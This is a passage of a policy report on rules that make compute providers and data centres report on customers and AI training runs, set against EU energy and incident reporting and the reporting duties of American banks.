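Without rules for foreign resellers, a customer could avoid an identity check by renting an American provider's capacity through one. The draft made the American provider responsible for its foreign resellers' identification programmes. Once the provider knew that a reseller had not corrected its failings, it had 30 days to end the relationship. The provider also had to suspend a reseller that persistently failed to report training runs.

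The coalition answered that customer lists are among a reseller's most valuable assets, and that giving them to a supplier that may compete for the same customers would cause serious commercial harm. It also asked what counts as reselling, since a company that builds an application on rented servers and sells access to it might or might not qualify.

The draft rules covered services that an American person owned or that ran on American soil. The preamble stated that an American provider's foreign subsidiary was not an American provider. It seems an American company could therefore have kept a data centre abroad outside the rules by owning it through a foreign subsidiary, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller of its parent's services.

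### The training report

The weakest part of the draft was the trigger for a training report, which was the provider's knowledge that a foreign customer's deal could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. A deal could also become reportable later, as in one of the department's examples, where an American company agrees to train a model that falls below the technical conditions, then learns during training that the model will meet them.

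The coalition objected that nobody could tell which models counted, because Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions afterwards. It argued that almost any model could help with some part of a cyberattack, even if only by generating phone numbers to dial, so a cautious provider would have to report every foreign customer that trained anything. This overstates the problem, since the 2023 order set a test of 10²⁶ operations that applied until Commerce replaced it. But the draft did not repeat that test, and a company facing a penalty for each violation would want the draft to include it. The department also intended to issue the conditions as "interpretive rules", which do not require public comment. The coalition argued that conditions which decide who must report are binding law, so the government must consult the public on them whatever it calls them.

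The second objection was that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and lack the staff to judge a model even if they could see it. The draft did not order providers to monitor anyone, but its annual certification required each provider to describe the tools it used to detect reportable training runs, which assumes that it had some. The disagreement arose largely because the trigger depended on what the model could do. A duty to report any customer that used more than a set number of chip-hours would have required only a billing system. The department had limited freedom to choose such a trigger, because its power came from an emergency over cyberattacks and the 2023 order tied the reports to models that could assist in such attacks.

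The coalition proposed letting providers rely on their customers' statements about what they were training. A provider's report would then only pass on the developer's self-report. As a precedent, the coalition cited a television rule that lets distributors rely on programme makers' certifications unless the distributor "knows or should have known" that a certification is false. With the same exception, a provider could ordinarily accept a customer's statement, but not if it had billed the customer for ten times the computing power that the statement implied.

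The department also asked whether providers should report "red flags", meaning signs of possible hacking. That would have added a report triggered by suspicion to the draft.

### Certification and the power to restrict customers

Every provider would have had to file the annual certification, whether or not its customers had done anything unusual. Each provider would have had to list its detection tools, its foreign resellers, the number of its customers and the date by which it would close accounts it still could not verify. A new provider would have had to file its first certification before serving any foreign customer.

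Only the special measures would have let the government cut customers off. The Secretary first had to find reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign person, or a significant number of people in a foreign country, was using American servers for cyberattacks. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary had to consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers' business. A measure lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. Providers had at least 180 days to comply, long enough for a cluster the size of Colossus 1 to complete the largest known training run.

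A large training run was not in itself a ground for special measures, so the department could not use them to stop a run unless it also had evidence of hacking. After receiving a training report, it could ask questions, recommend precautions to the provider or review the transaction under a separate procedure.

The coalition also disputed the draft's legal basis. IEEPA covers transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, and the coalition argued that collecting details from American customers to find the foreign ones went beyond that scope. No court ruled on this because the draft never took effect.

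### The September 2024 proposal: quarterly reports

The second draft, from September 11, 2024, covered the duties based on the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presented it as a rule for leading developers and cloud providers. Unlike the January draft, the September draft consisted almost entirely of reporting requirements.

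The text in the Federal Register (2024) lays out a sequence of steps:

1. A company notifies the bureau by email each quarter if it is carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or is acquiring or building a cluster above 10²⁰ OP/s. It includes anything it plans for the next six months, so a notice due on April 15 covers plans up to October 15.
2. The bureau sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
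3. If a filing is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. It has seven days to answer requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this each quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it can stop.

The six-month horizon was a clear improvement on the January draft, under which a report might have arrived after training began. The bureau also stopped requiring a cluster's machines to be in a single data centre, a condition that would have let a company avoid reporting by spreading linked machines over two sites, but it raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits a second. It excluded "sparsity", a technique that lets chips skip some calculations and manufacturers advertise higher speeds. It still did not specify the numerical precision.

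Compute providers would have had little to report. The bureau's list of question topics covered a developer's training plans, its protection of the finished model, its safety tests and other risks. The bureau could add other questions, but the list did not mention a cluster's tenants, location or capacity, although the 2023 order had specifically required reports of location and capacity. A firm that only rented out chips would have notified the bureau of its cluster and then received questions mostly about models it had not trained. It was also unclear whether a tenant that leased an entire cluster, as Anthropic has at Colossus 1, would have "come into possession" of it and owed a notice too.

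The draft did not require companies to verify anything or cut off anyone's access. The government could have checked their answers, since the Defense Production Act allows it to inspect a company's records and premises, but the draft set up no routine for doing so. The Act also bars the government from publishing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence.

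The burden was small. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies, and perhaps none, exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for training runs. That is no longer true, as GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is more than nine times the threshold.

Some companies had already reported by then, in response to a mandatory survey that the bureau sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, says that both major developers and compute providers answered. Companies therefore went through one round of reporting under the Defense Production Act, but no provider ever had to report on a foreign customer's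 training run.

### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct under the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners, and the instruction to make providers report foreign training runs and police their resellers.

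The 2021 order, which Trump had signed, remained in force after the revocation. *House Document 119-13*, a White House letter to the Congress that took office in January 2025, lists it among the orders that deal with the continuing cyber emergency. Commerce can still use it to require identity checks and record keeping, and to restrict foreign customers.

The January 2024 draft thus lost one of the two orders it was based on. A final rule based on the 2021 order alone would make providers record, verify and enforce, but it would have no clear mandate for reports on AI training. The identity checks would remain because they came from that older order, which had a different purpose.

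The quarterly reporting proposal also lost its mandate, but the government's power to survey industry comes from the Defense Production Act, not Biden's order. An earlier order had delegated that power to Commerce. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, a later administration could send out another survey without a new law.

Neither draft appears to have become a final rule by December 2026. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the September draft as still a proposal shortly before the change of government.

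### State laws and bills in Congress

California came close to regulating compute providers in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, is best known for the duties it proposed for developers, but it would also have covered anyone operating a cluster above 10²⁰ OP/s. Operators' duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

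The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and keep the records for seven years. It would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, confirm the customer's details again before each further use on that scale, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was running. The bill did not require operators to report large runs as they happened, and the state's attorney general would have seen the records only on request. Unlike the federal drafts, the bill made no distinction between American and foreign customers, so its coverage was wider in that respect.

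Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. The same criticism applies to any duty with a size threshold, including all those in this section.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the duties on cluster operators. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to report safety incidents. Such laws cover Google because it trains models, but they don't cover a company that only rents out chips.

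Three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were pending in Congress at the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. These provisions concern models and their developers, and none would require a compute provider to report on a tenant. Each bill's definitions, which Congress can still change, would determine whether a firm that only rents out chips had any other duties to the new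 regulator.

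## Energy and security-incident reports that data centres already file

Large data centres in the European Union already send the authorities a yearly report on electricity, water and heat. Cloud companies and data-centre operators must also report serious security incidents within days. Both requirements apply to many of the companies that a duty to report AI training would cover, though neither was designed to track AI.

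### The EU's yearly energy return

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 created the yearly duty, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. Operators must report on every data centre with at least 500 kW of installed computing load. This threshold is low by AI standards, since a server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kW and about 400 of the chips would therefore reach it. Colossus 1 has over 300 MW, about 600 times the threshold.

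The duty covers in-house computing, which the American rules on foreign customers left out. The regulation requires reports from operators of "enterprise" data centres, which serve only the company that runs them; "co-hosting" sites, where customers use the operator's servers; and "colocation" sites, where customers install their own. The operator of a colocation site is the company that manages the building, so a cloud firm that keeps its chips there is only a customer and files no report of its own.

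EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre trade association, counts 31 data points in four groups.

| Group | Data points | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| The site | 7 | Name, owner and operator, municipality, type, opening date, back-up for power and cooling |
| Energy and sustainability | 18 | Installed computing load, floor area, total energy use, energy used by computing equipment, water, reused heat, renewable energy |
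| Computing capacity | 2 | Performance rating of the servers, amount of storage |
| Data traffic | 4 | Bandwidth and total data, incoming and outgoing |

No field records who the customers are or what they run. The servers' performance rating, which is the sum of their scores on a standard efficiency test called SERT, comes closest to measuring compute, but it works badly for AI hardware. Consultants who reviewed the scheme for the Commission concluded that its definition was possibly too loose, and that it did not work for servers built around GPUs. Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres, warned that the European database was not properly structured to receive the figure. It suggested that a simple measure in teraflops, or trillions of operations a second, could be ready quickly. Officials could have used such a measure to compare European sites with the American threshold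 of 10²⁰ OP/s.

Each return covers the previous calendar year. The first was due on September 15, 2024, and later ones are due every May 15. Operators file through a national system where one exists and otherwise directly to the European database. Each member state can see the returns from its own territory, and the Commission can see all of them.

Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The European Commission publishes totals and averages on an online dashboard, including the number of sites, installed load, energy and water use, and efficiency. It withholds averages for any category with fewer than three sites. The directive also requires operators to publish much of the same information themselves, but they may leave out trade secrets.

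The largest published size category is "more than 10 MW". The 50,000 H100s in the earlier training-run example would need about 60 MW, so a site that could house them would fall into the same category as a 12 MW site.

### How many reported

In the first round, 770 of the EU's estimated 2,199 data centres reported, a response rate of 35%, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by the consultants EY, AIT and Borderstep. The rate was 73% in Germany, 50% in France and 15% in Ireland. Six countries supplied no usable data.

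The share of operators required to report that did so is unknown, because nobody has a full list of them. The consultants took their total of 2,199 sites mainly from a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily, and could not tell how many of those sites exceeded the 500 kW threshold. Only 608 of the sites that reported were known to exceed it. If all 2,199 had exceeded it, the compliance rate would have been about 28%. Many were probably smaller, so the true rate was probably higher.

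New returns were still arriving in June 2025, nine months after the deadline. Colocation operators, which filed more than half of the returns, had particular difficulty because they often cannot see how their customers' servers perform, and their contracts may forbid them to pass on what they do know. The regulation lets them collect the figures from customers through an anonymous internal system, in which case the operator may not know which customer supplied which number. The same problem would arise if whoever manages the building had to report training runs.

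The penalties were also weak. In *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*, the Green Web Foundation said it knew of no consequences for failing to report, but the Commission's consultants found that some national schemes do have penalties.

### How good the figures were

The consultants judged 76.8% of the reporting sites reliable because their figures were plausible and consistent. They did not compare the figures with electricity bills or visit the sites, so figures that passed their tests could still be wrong.

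The weakest result was for full-load hours, a site's energy use divided by its installed power. This ratio indicates how heavily the machines are used, which would be useful to an official looking for AI clusters. Nearly a third of the sites gave no usable figure. Some had values above 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year.

The averages also look wrong. The mean installed computing load was about 17 MW, while the median was 1.3 MW. Roughly 720 sites gave a valid figure, so the mean implies a total of more than 12 GW. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* puts the capacity of all the EU's data centres at 12 GW in 2025, and a third of the sites are unlikely to have held all of it. The reported energy use also suggests that the load figures are too high, since it would mean that the average site ran its computers at about a tenth of their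 capacity. Some operators probably entered watts as kilowatts, and the consultants also suspected this kind of mistake.

By March 2026 operators had completed a second round of reporting. Uptime Institute (2025) examined the Dutch returns for 2024 and found that 27% of the facilities, with 48% of the reported floor space, had omitted their total energy use, the energy used by their computing equipment, or both. It expected similar gaps across Europe. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argues in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) that the data are still too limited to set performance standards. Its members would have to meet those standards, so it has an interest in delaying them, but the Dutch figures support its complaint about the data.

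### Who checks

Member states are mostly responsible for checking the data. Some national systems reject impossible values automatically and have experts review unusual ones. The Commission's platform had no automated validation in the first round, so an operator could submit a figure a thousand times too large without getting a warning.

The European Commission proposed changes in a March 2026 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). The platform would run logical checks and warn operators about likely mistakes. National authorities would have until August 15 each year to examine the returns. The draft would also drop the data-traffic fields, which many operators had found hard to fill in.

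Under the same plan, each data centre would receive a public label grading its energy and water use from A to G. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), which describes a revised July 2026 draft that still needed approval. The labels would be the scheme's first public information about individual sites, but would not cover computing power. Independent auditing of the returns is only an option for a later review, which the July draft sets for the end of 2028.

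The Commission has been stricter with cloud companies that want to sell to governments. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed in June 2026, would rate cloud services by how well they are protected from foreign control. For the three higher ratings, an independent auditor would have to examine the company's evidence, and national authorities could inspect its premises. These checks would apply only to companies that seek a rating. The proposal shows that the Commission considers outside audits of cloud companies workable, even though it has not required them for energy returns.

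### Security incidents

The EU's second cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, requires companies in important sectors to report significant security incidents. It covers cloud providers and companies that sell data-centre services. A report goes to the national authority or its computer emergency team in three stages:

1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the incident, stating whether the company suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries may be affected.
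2. A fuller notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of the severity and the impact.
3. A final report within a month of that notification, covering the likely root cause and the remedies.

The stages let a company report an incident before it knows what happened. In 2024 the Commission set more specific criteria for which incidents count as significant for digital companies. For cloud services, these include a complete outage of more than 30 minutes and a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data held by the service. If a thief copied a developer's model from a cloud provider's servers, the provider would have to report it. This is probably the closest the directive comes to AI development.

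NIS2's definition of a data-centre service excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes. Companies such as Meta still have duties under the directive as operators of social networks, but a private developer with its own cluster might have none.

The American counterpart is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. It requires companies to report a major incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty takes effect only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. The draft would cover many large companies in critical sectors, including information technology, so it would apply to the main cloud providers.

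Yearly energy returns and incident reports differ in when they arrive and in what officials can infer when one is missing. Suppose a training run began on January 1, 2026 and lasted four months. The electricity it used would appear in the return due on May 15, 2027, a year after the run ended. An incident report about the same data centre could reach the authorities the day after an incident, but only if something went wrong. If a known data centre sends no yearly return, officials can see that one is missing and ask for it. If it sends no incident report, they can't tell whether nothing happened or the operator failed to report it, and the same is true when no training run is reported.

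Companies that must report significant security incidents decide for themselves which incidents are significant, so a company that fears embarrassment has some freedom to treat an incident as insignificant and not report it.

### AI reports outside the United States

In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were attempting to impose reporting duties on AI firms and compute providers. Outside the United States, the duties that followed apply to firms that develop or offer AI. No law in the EU, the United Kingdom, China, South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia appears to require a compute provider to tell the authorities which customers use its machines for AI, or that a customer has begun a large training run.

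The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The company that supplies the computing power has no duty to notify anyone. The Act calls the developer the "provider" of the model, which is easy to confuse with the compute provider.

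The threshold is a tenth of the American one. The run on 50,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass it on the sixth day. Developers plan such runs well in advance and usually know beforehand that they will exceed the threshold, so the notice can fall due before training begins. But the company that owns the chips sends the Commission no matching report, so the Commission has nothing from the data centre to check against if a developer understates its total or sends no notice.

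South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also places its safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations on AI companies, which must report to the government on how they manage the risks. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public file information about their algorithms with the internet regulator. The filing covers the service and its operator, and does not involve the compute provider that rented out the chips.

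The other three countries have concentrated on security. British cloud providers must report serious incidents to the Information Commissioner, and a bill introduced in November 2025 would extend incident reporting to large data centres. Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to create a similar duty for major cloud and data-centre companies that its regulator designates. Malaysia requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Since July 2025 it has also required 30 days' notice from anyone who exports or tranships advanced AI chips of American origin. Officials would therefore learn of chips leaving the country, but not of a foreign developer renting them inside it.

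### What officials could learn about AI

The energy returns are most useful for identifying large data centres. A complete and accurate set would show the Commission where each one in the EU is, who owns it, how much computing load it contains and how fast it is growing. Officials could then list the sites that could house a very large training run. In the first round, only 55 sites reported more than 10 MW, including 22 in Germany and 16 in France. Even if many more failed to report, the list would be short enough for officials to contact every operator on it.

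The energy returns did not show which sites contain AI chips. A large load might belong to a bank, a video service or an ordinary cloud business. High power use per square metre would be a clue, since AI servers draw unusually high power for the space they occupy. But the consultants found that a substantial share of the reported densities were implausibly low, and the performance rating that should identify AI sites does not work for GPUs.

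An annual total also would not reveal a particular training run. The 50,000 H100s would use about 135 GWh in 90 days. If they spent the rest of the year answering users' requests, the operator would report a single figure for both uses, perhaps four times as large. Electricity readings taken every few seconds can reveal more about a workload, but operators do not have to submit them.

The Commission could in principle compare developers' reports with data centres' energy reports. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's training compute, training time and energy use, and to provide this to the Commission on request. If a developer named the site where it trained a model, officials could check whether the site had enough power for the claimed run. If the developer claimed to have used 135 GWh at a site that reported 40 GWh for the whole year, at least one of the two figures would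 be wrong. The comparison would be much less effective at detecting a developer that understated its run, because other customers' work could account for the remaining electricity.

The comparison is further limited because the AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, while the energy returns cover only data centres in the EU. A model trained in Texas and sold in Germany requires a notice under the AI Act, but the Texas data centre does not report to the European energy database.

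The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act may make European reporting more relevant to AI. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) explains that the Commission and member states would collect information on computing resources, data-centre capacity and the projected demand for cloud and AI services. The purpose is to spot shortages and guide investment. National totals would be enough for that, but officials would need figures for each site and customer to identify who was training a large model.

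## Reports triggered by suspicion: what banks file and what it achieves

American banks must judge their customers before reporting on them, whereas European data centres can file their energy returns and incident reports without doing so. The banks have reported on their customers since the 1970s, and Egan and Heim modelled their plan for compute providers on the rules banks follow.

Those rules come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which limits bank secrecy. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's reporting rules in 1974. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the Act and stores the reports. About 335,000 businesses file them, including casinos and money-transfer firms, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

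### From a new account to an inspection

Suppose a small trading company opens an account at an American bank and starts to deposit cash.

1. The bank collects the company's details, verifies its identity, finds out who owns it and keeps the records.
2. The bank monitors the account. Large banks use software that searches for set patterns, such as money that arrives and leaves within hours, and employees review the alerts.
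3. If the company deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank sends FinCEN a currency transaction report (CTR). This is a threshold report, so a busy restaurant sets it off as surely as a drug dealer does.
4. If a transaction involves $5,000 or more and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR). The SAR includes a written account of what seems wrong. The bank normally has 30 days from the time it notices the problem.
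5. The bank must not tell the company about the SAR.
6. Government examiners test whether the bank has done all this. FinCEN leaves the examinations to seven other agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

A customer who learned of a SAR might sue the bank for breach of confidence, so federal law protects the bank and its employees from liability for filing one. The ban on tipping off stops a suspect from moving the money or destroying evidence. It also leaves bank employees unsure what they may say when they question a customer or close an account. FinCEN and the banking regulators issued a joint statement on that problem in September 2026, according to *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a list from NASCUS, an association of credit-union supervisors.

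The bank must record the company's details, verify its identity, report to FinCEN, and refuse or close the account if it cannot establish who the customer is. All four duties apply to the same customer, but they are separate, and filing a SAR does not oblige the bank to stop the transaction. BuzzFeed News, which obtained many SARs, reported experts' complaints that banks can flag a suspicious payment, process it anyway and profit from it.

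A bank only has to add up cash to file a CTR, but somebody has to examine the account to file a SAR. A bank can't avoid this duty by declining to look, because having "reason to suspect" is enough to trigger it. The regulations also require banks to monitor transactions for suspicious activity, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Banks therefore have to search for suspicious activity as well as report it. The Commerce Department's January 2024 draft for cloud firms did not go that far.

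### What investigators do with the reports

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day. The number of SARs has roughly doubled since 2019, when GAO put it at a little over 2.3 million. Businesses also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal 2025.

Investigators never open most CTRs. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) examined the 167 million that businesses filed from 2014 to 2023, and found that law enforcement agencies had opened 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. The share was only slightly higher, at 7.6%, for reports from 2014, the oldest in the sample. These figures could be too low, because an investigator can read a report's main details on the results page without the portal recording it, or too high, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at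 once and read none of them.

This is partly because the $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs.

The reports can be useful even though few are opened, because investigators look up names in them when they need to. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies with direct access had used currency transaction reports (CTRs) in the previous three years, and 91% called them important. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency.

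SARs are much more likely than CTRs to start investigations. The criminal investigation branch of the IRS found a SAR, CTR or similar report on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases it opened in 2025, according to FinCEN, but only 11.7% of its cases began with such a report. Of the cases that did, 89% began with a SAR and 9% with a CTR, although businesses file more than four CTRs for every SAR. A SAR was therefore roughly 40 times as likely as a CTR to start a case.

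The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, divided the 5,957 arrests that the FBI linked to reports by the year's 28.7 million reports of all kinds, and got a success rate of 0.02%. This rate understates how useful the reports are, because it counts only one agency's arrests and an arrest can draw on many reports. Cato argues more convincingly that if the reports mainly help after the police already suspect someone, the police could get a warrant for the bank's own records, and banks would not need to report in advance.

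An investigator who has a suspect's name may not know which bank to ask. FinCEN can send the name to nearly 14,000 institutions at once, and its 1,065 such requests in 2025 produced more than 64,000 matches. About two thirds of the agencies in GAO's survey said they could have used these requests instead of CTRs, but only a quarter said the requests would have been as efficient.

Nobody knows how many convictions depended on the reports. GAO found in 2022 that agencies largely don't record how they use the reports or what comes of them. FinCEN therefore can't give banks comprehensive feedback on which reports help, and without it banks have little basis for filing fewer.

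### How more reports can carry less information

Előd Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) offers an explanation for the growth in SARs. It models a bank that examines a transfer and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank decides whether to report the transfer, and the government uses that decision to choose how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it later proves laundering in a transfer the bank did not report, but it does not fine the bank for needless reports.

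Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transfers are money laundering, and its monitoring correctly classifies 90% of both laundering and honest transfers. It flags 90 laundering transfers and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. A flagged transfer then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering (90 ÷ 1,080), compared with 0.11% for an unflagged one (10 ÷ 8,920).

Suppose also that it costs the government $10,000 to establish the truth about a transfer with certainty, and that prosecuting a case of laundering is worth $200,000 to society. Takáts assumes that the cost of an investigation rises with the square of the effort. The best level of effort is then:

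chance of finding the truth = chance of laundering × $200,000 ÷ (2 × $10,000)

That gives 83% for a flagged transfer the bank reports and 1.1% for one it does not report. If monitoring costs the bank $10 a transfer and filing costs $100 a report, the outcome depends on the size of the fine.

| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Transfers resolved by investigators | Laundering cases prosecuted |
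|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $23,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| About $206,000 to $8 million | Reports the transfers it flags | 1,080 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Above $8 million | Reports every transfer | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The model has no stable outcome of this simple kind between about $23,000 and $206,000. If the bank does not monitor, the government has a 10% chance of finding the truth about each transfer, which is enough to make monitoring worthwhile. But if the bank does monitor, the government investigates unreported transfers so rarely that monitoring is no longer worthwhile.

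Very high fines make the bank report transfers that it has no reason to suspect. Such a transfer has a 1-in-892 chance of being laundering, and the government would discover the laundering only 1.1% of the time. Not reporting the transfer therefore costs the bank, on average, about one 80,000th of the fine. Once the fine passes $8 million, that average loss exceeds the $100 cost of a report, so the bank reports everything. The government then cannot tell which transfers the bank suspected. It resolves as many transfers as before, but spreads its effort evenly across them all and prosecutes no more cases than if the bank had reported nothing.

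Takáts proposes lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of filing and raise the highest safe fine to $16 million. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because a government that cares more about a crime investigates more of the unreported transfers, so a bank that misses a case is already more likely to be fined.

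The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts found that American banks' yearly filings of suspicious activity reports grew about twice as fast after 2001 as before, while money laundering prosecutions fell from their 1999 peak. National totals don't show how much of this was due to fines and how much to other changes, such as prosecutors' new priorities after the September 11 attacks. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks were filing reports to avoid trouble, whether or not they found a transaction suspicious.

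Italian data suggest otherwise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' filings before and after official inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only poor-quality ones. Those banks had probably been reporting too little, so more pressure improved the information officials received. Whether stricter enforcement helps seems to depend on how much pressure banks are already under.

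### TD Bank: no monitoring, few suspicions

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion. From January 2018 to April 2024 it had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank deliberately excluded from its monitoring software most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the main American network for routine payments.

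Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). A jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before the bank reported it. Executives had ordered that the budget not grow from year to year, and the bank added no new monitoring patterns from at least 2014 until late 2022.

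Even the threshold reports failed. One network deposited cash in amounts far above $10,000 and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The employees left the depositor's name out of the required reports, so FinCEN could see that someone had deposited a lot of cash but not who it was.

TD Bank's filings did not show what it had failed to report. Federal regulators and the bank's own auditors found problems by examining its monitoring programme, and raised them repeatedly over the decade. The bank changed little, so examination alone was not enough either. In Takáts's terms, the penalty the bank expected was too low to make monitoring worth its cost.

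A compute provider with a duty to report suspicious workloads could fail in the same way. If it never built the tools to detect them, it would file nothing, just like a provider with only honest customers. A report based on chip-hours is harder to neglect, because the provider has to count chip-hours to get paid.

### Splitting cash and splitting computing jobs

When banks began to report large cash transactions, some customers broke their deposits into amounts below $10,000 and spread them over several days, accounts or people. This is called structuring and is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Egan and Heim note that such evasion increased after the 1985 fine on the Bank of Boston made other banks take reporting seriously.

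In 1987 the Treasury told banks to treat cash transactions made in one day as a single transaction if they knew that the same person was behind them. Structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid a report, also leaves a pattern that a bank can report as suspicious. From 2019 to 2023 banks and other businesses noted more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year in their SARs. Many investigators told GAO that this is a reason to keep CTRs, because criminals who try to avoid a CTR may trigger a SAR.

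A developer could divide a training run in a similar way. The run in the earlier example, on 50,000 H100s for 90 days, takes about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer split the work evenly between two providers, each would see only 0.8 × 10²⁶, below a threshold of 10²⁶. Training at two distant sites at once is hard, but training at one and then the other is easier, since the developer can save the half-trained model and move it.

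Egan and Heim would require each provider to check whether one customer is behind several accounts, and would let providers share information about customers who buy from more than one of them. They warn that American competition law may restrict such sharing, but banks have a specific legal right to do it. More than 7,200 institutions had registered to share information in 2025, and businesses mentioned such exchanges in over 65,000 SARs.

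Using several providers is also weaker evidence of evasion than making several $9,900 deposits. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX because it needs more chips than any one of them will supply. A simpler remedy would be for providers to report at a much lower threshold and for the authority to add up the totals for each developer.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

American policy has recently moved towards fewer reporting duties, and the largest change concerned company ownership. Egan and Heim had pointed to a new federal register of companies' owners as the solution to shell companies, which hide who controls an account. In March 2025, according to GAO, FinCEN exempted about 99% of the companies that had to supply this information. It made the change final in August 2026. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to restore the duty and stop FinCEN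 from deleting the data it had already collected, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Without the register, compute providers and any officials checking their work would find it harder to tell a genuine start-up from a front company.

FinCEN also withdrew several proposals that would have added duties. In October 2026 it dropped two on cryptocurrency, including one that would have required banks to record, verify and report certain transfers to wallets that customers control themselves. FinCEN (2026) cited the comments it had received and the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda.

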